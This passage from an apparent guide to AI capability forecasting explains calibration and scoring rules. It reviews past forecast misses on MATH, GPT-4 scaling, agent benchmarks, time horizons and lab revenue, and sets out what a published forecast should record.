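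Conditional forecasts are easy to misread when the condition depends on AI capability. For example, futures in which AI has not doubled the speed of research by 2029 include many in which AI improved slowly for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of money. A forecast conditional on no doubling will therefore give later dates than one that assumes someone deliberately kept AI out of research and nothing else changed. A government that wants to know what such a restriction would achieve needs the second forecast, and to produce it the modeller has to include the feedback from AI to AI research in the model and then switch it off.

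## Checking past forecasts and tracing their errors

A forecaster who gives an 80% range is claiming that about four in five such ranges will contain the outcome. Coverage is the share that actually do. It is easy to calculate but unreliable with few forecasts. Suppose a forecaster publishes ten 90% ranges for independent outcomes. If the stated confidence is right, all ten ranges will contain their outcomes only 35% of the time. If each range has only a 70% chance, at least nine will still succeed 15% of the time. Coverage also ignores width, so a forecaster can get exactly 90% coverage with nine very wide ranges that contain their outcomes and one very narrow range that misses.

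A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they state what they believe. For yes-or-no questions, a common choice is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk during 2025, 65% for the risk from models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If the last rating had not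 risen, the average would have been 0.12.

The interval score for a numerical forecast is the width of the forecast range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, so a forecaster gains nothing by making the range too wide or too narrow.

Backtests let forecasters test a method against the past instead of waiting years for outcomes. But people who design a backtest usually know how the past turned out, and may unintentionally choose a method that fits it.

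### Few outcomes with shared causes

Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even a large tournament produces few of them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in 2022, and 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

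AI forecasts also tend to succeed or fail together, because one new model can set records on many benchmarks. If n forecast errors all have a correlation of r with each other, their average is only as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors. The 2025 survey asked about five benchmarks, which would be worth about 1.7 independent tests if their forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5. Having 421 respondents doesn't increase that number, since they were all forecasting the same year.

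Track records can also mislead when events are rare. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who always says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%, and there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without one.

A list of hits and misses provides less information if the predictions had no probabilities attached. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be about right for predictions made with 50% confidence but poor for predictions made with 80% confidence.

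### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind, who competed for prizes, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had created, on which the best score was then 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the best score reached 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

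The score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, was also far out in the tail of the forecast, at 68% compared with a prediction of 57.1%. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on video recognition, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on MATH, and the result was published on the day the forecast resolved. A day earlier the best score was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasting platform, Hypermind, also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. But Eli Lifland, who took part, was 90% sure that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit.

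The main error was probably structural, because the forecasters expected scores to climb slowly from near zero. One reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that the only scores available in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without a chain of thought, so 6.9% may also have understated what existing models could do. The reader cited a precedent in LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

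Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the next year's results were at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had also written that he expected the gains to come from larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. A forecast can therefore score well even if its explanation is incomplete.

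### GPT-4's loss and coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast with far fewer unknowns. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c to smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, and did so very accurately.

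OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) would fall as a power of compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, because very low pass rates are difficult to estimate, and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

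A thousandfold increase in compute takes 4.3 years if compute grows fivefold a year. But OpenAI knew how much compute it would use and kept its methods the same, so the test covered only structural and parametric uncertainty, along with random variation in a single training run. OpenAI also left out the hardest problems, which were the most likely to need skills that the small models lacked. It did not disclose the training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast error on the easiest group came from the formula or its constants.

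The same report includes a clear structural failure of extrapolation. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) later fitted a similar formula to the chance of solving a problem in k attempts. As k increased, one of the formula's constants rose by about four orders of magnitude. Anyone forecasting a pass rate therefore has to state how many attempts the model gets.

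### A backtest and the year after it

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. They split 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted scores for the next. They then added that next group to the fitting data and repeated the process.

Predicting the leading models' scores directly from their release dates gave a typical (root-mean-square) error of 12.5 percentage points, and predicting them from training compute gave 11.9. Using the date to predict a summary of other benchmark scores, and then the target score from that summary, reduced the error to 8.2 points. Replacing the summary with Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, gave an error of 9.5 points. Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo version for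 their forecasts because almost all leading models had Elo ratings.

The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where a score of 1 is the level of human experts). The table compares the forecasts with the medians from the 2025 survey. The RE-Bench forecast assumed little elicitation, while the other two assumed strong elicitation.

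| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts had a typical error of 12 percentage points on the two benchmarks scored in per cent, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. Some of the backtest's test periods were only two months long, while the forecasts looked almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that almost all their data came from before reasoning models, so progress might be faster than they predicted. The misses on Cybench and RE-Bench therefore seem mainly structural. The starting level for Cybench was probably also too low, because developers had made little effort to get high scores on it.

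The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The many models Epoch AI had run on that benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, and a single system would have had to solve about that many to match either forecast. Pimpale and colleagues used an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, and a lower ceiling might have worked better. Epoch AI adds that the shortfall could be due to chance.

They also gave 95% ranges for the dates when models would reach certain scores. They expected a RE-Bench score of 1 around December 2026, with a range from August 2025 to May 2033. The best score passed 1 by the end of 2025, although testers had run only five of the seven tasks. The range contained the outcome, but that is weak evidence of good calibration when the range is nearly eight years wide.

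### Panels that started too low

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports its panel's forecasts from late 2025 for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Because the forecasts were for the best score, the 2026 result will be at least 33% even if later models do worse on new problems.

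A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous leaders had solved one each. If GPT-5.2 had a 14% chance on each problem, it would solve five or more only about 5% of the time, so its result was unlikely to be luck alone. But a starting score based on one solved problem is a very imprecise measure of initial capability. Initial-condition uncertainty probably accounts for a large part of the forecast error, though the test set is too small to distinguish its effect from that of faster growth.

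In spring 2026, the same panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The survey opened on 20 April and gave the current level as 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median and nearly reached the other two.

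The question stays open until the end of December, but most of the error in the starting level is already visible. The experts' median forecast implied growth by a factor of 2.27. The same growth from a starting level of 3 hours 6 minutes would give about seven hours.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, it had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was an exception, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion.

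The misses had several causes. The group's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI software research looked too fast mainly because the group later lowered its estimate for early 2025. This is an initial-condition error. The prediction for the 80% time horizon involved a mistake in a graph. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the group's model. Alcamo and Bartnicki would have called the graph mistake an error of model operation.

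The overall grade depends on how the group averages its results. The 65% comes from averaging categories, while the median of the 15 individual predictions is 84%. The group averages by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which it considers less informative about capability. That reason is sensible, but a group that chooses the weights after seeing the results can influence its own grade.

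The group then stretched the scenario to match the slower pace. AI's rapid takeover of AI research, which the scenario puts in 2027, would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This adjustment corrects the speed but assumes the shape of the curve is right. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's expected dates had moved slightly earlier again.

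Metaculus forecasts for AGI also moved later. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than in the forecasts from a year before. In 2020 the median forecast had been 50 years away. AGI as Metaculus defines it has not arrived, so the revision shows only that forecasters came to think their earlier dates were too soon.

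The median respondent to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

### Tracing a miss

A forecaster can divide a miss among the four kinds by rerunning the forecast, adding one correction at a time. In the small model, the forecaster first replaces h₀ with the best later estimate of the starting level, then replaces c with the actual growth in compute, and finally refits a and s with newer data, excluding the outcome itself. Any remaining gap is structural or process error. The forecaster cannot separate those two from one outcome, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a structural fault.

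The order of the corrections can matter. Suppose compute tripled each year instead of growing fivefold. Correcting c removes 0.53 doublings a year if s is still 0.71, but 0.62 if the forecaster has already raised s to 0.84.

The clearest published numbers for such a calculation come from a revenue forecast in the 2025 survey. Respondents were told that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

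| Correction | Result | Remaining miss, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16.0 billion | 0.93 |
| True starting level ($6.4 billion), same 3.4-fold growth | $21.8 billion | 0.48 |
| True inputs | Impossible: the survey recorded none | – |
| Refitted growth rate | Impossible without earlier revenue data | – |

The correction to the starting level seems to explain about half of the miss. The other half could come from any of the other kinds of uncertainty. Revenue grew 4.75-fold in 2025, and putting that figure into the forecast would remove the rest of the error, but only because it uses the actual result.

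Even the first half is uncertain, because the $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024 and respondents may have noticed this. If they did, they were forecasting 16 months of growth, and 3.4-fold growth over 16 months is 2.5-fold a year. Twelve months of growth at that rate from the true December figure gives $16.0 billion again, so the old figure would explain none of the miss. Epoch AI also thinks respondents mainly underestimated growth, since many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year.

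Errors in capability forecasts are usually harder to trace. The MATH forecasters published probabilities without a model that could be rerun. Pimpale and colleagues published their code, but its only input is the release date, so a slowdown in compute growth would have looked like a structural error. Company secrecy makes it hard to trace errors in forecasts that do use compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that no leading developer greatly exceeded GPT-4.5's training compute in 2025, but the group is very unsure.

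Checking the inputs separately is still useful because it can reveal a wrong input before the forecast date arrives. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) cites an audit by Nathan Delisle that did this for a 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027.

### What a forecast should publish

Other people can trace a forecast's errors only if the forecaster records its parts in advance. The record should be complete enough for them to rerun the calculation. This example uses the small model and is only an illustration.

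| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | The date when a publicly available system first has a 50% time horizon of one working month (167 hours) on software tasks, with fixed tools and a fixed budget. Cheating counts as failure. An independent tester named in advance decides, using new private tasks. |
| Starting measurement | 16 hours in March 2026, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours. |
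| Input scenarios | Training compute grows 7×, 5× or 2× a year, with equal weights. |
| Parameter ranges | A doubling time of 131 days (95% range 107 to 161) for the trend since 2023. Efficiency triples each year, and s is set to match past growth. |
| Rival forms | Exponential trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024, with equal weights. Shown separately: an S-curve with a 400-hour ceiling (516 days) and a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time (393 days). |
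| Left out | Process error, long pauses, unreleased systems and any speed-up of AI research by AI. |
| Forecast | Median June 2027, with an 80% range from December 2026 to December 2028. The chance is 31% by March 2027 and 80% by March 2028. |

Measuring the target requires new tasks because METR's current suite has none as long as a working month. The forecaster should also keep every published version of the forecast, with its date, so that later revisions don't replace the original.

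Readers can score the two probabilities once the outcomes are known. If a system first reaches the target between March 2027 and March 2028, their average Brier score is 0.07. If one reaches it earlier, the average is 0.26, and if none reaches it by March 2028, the average is 0.37.
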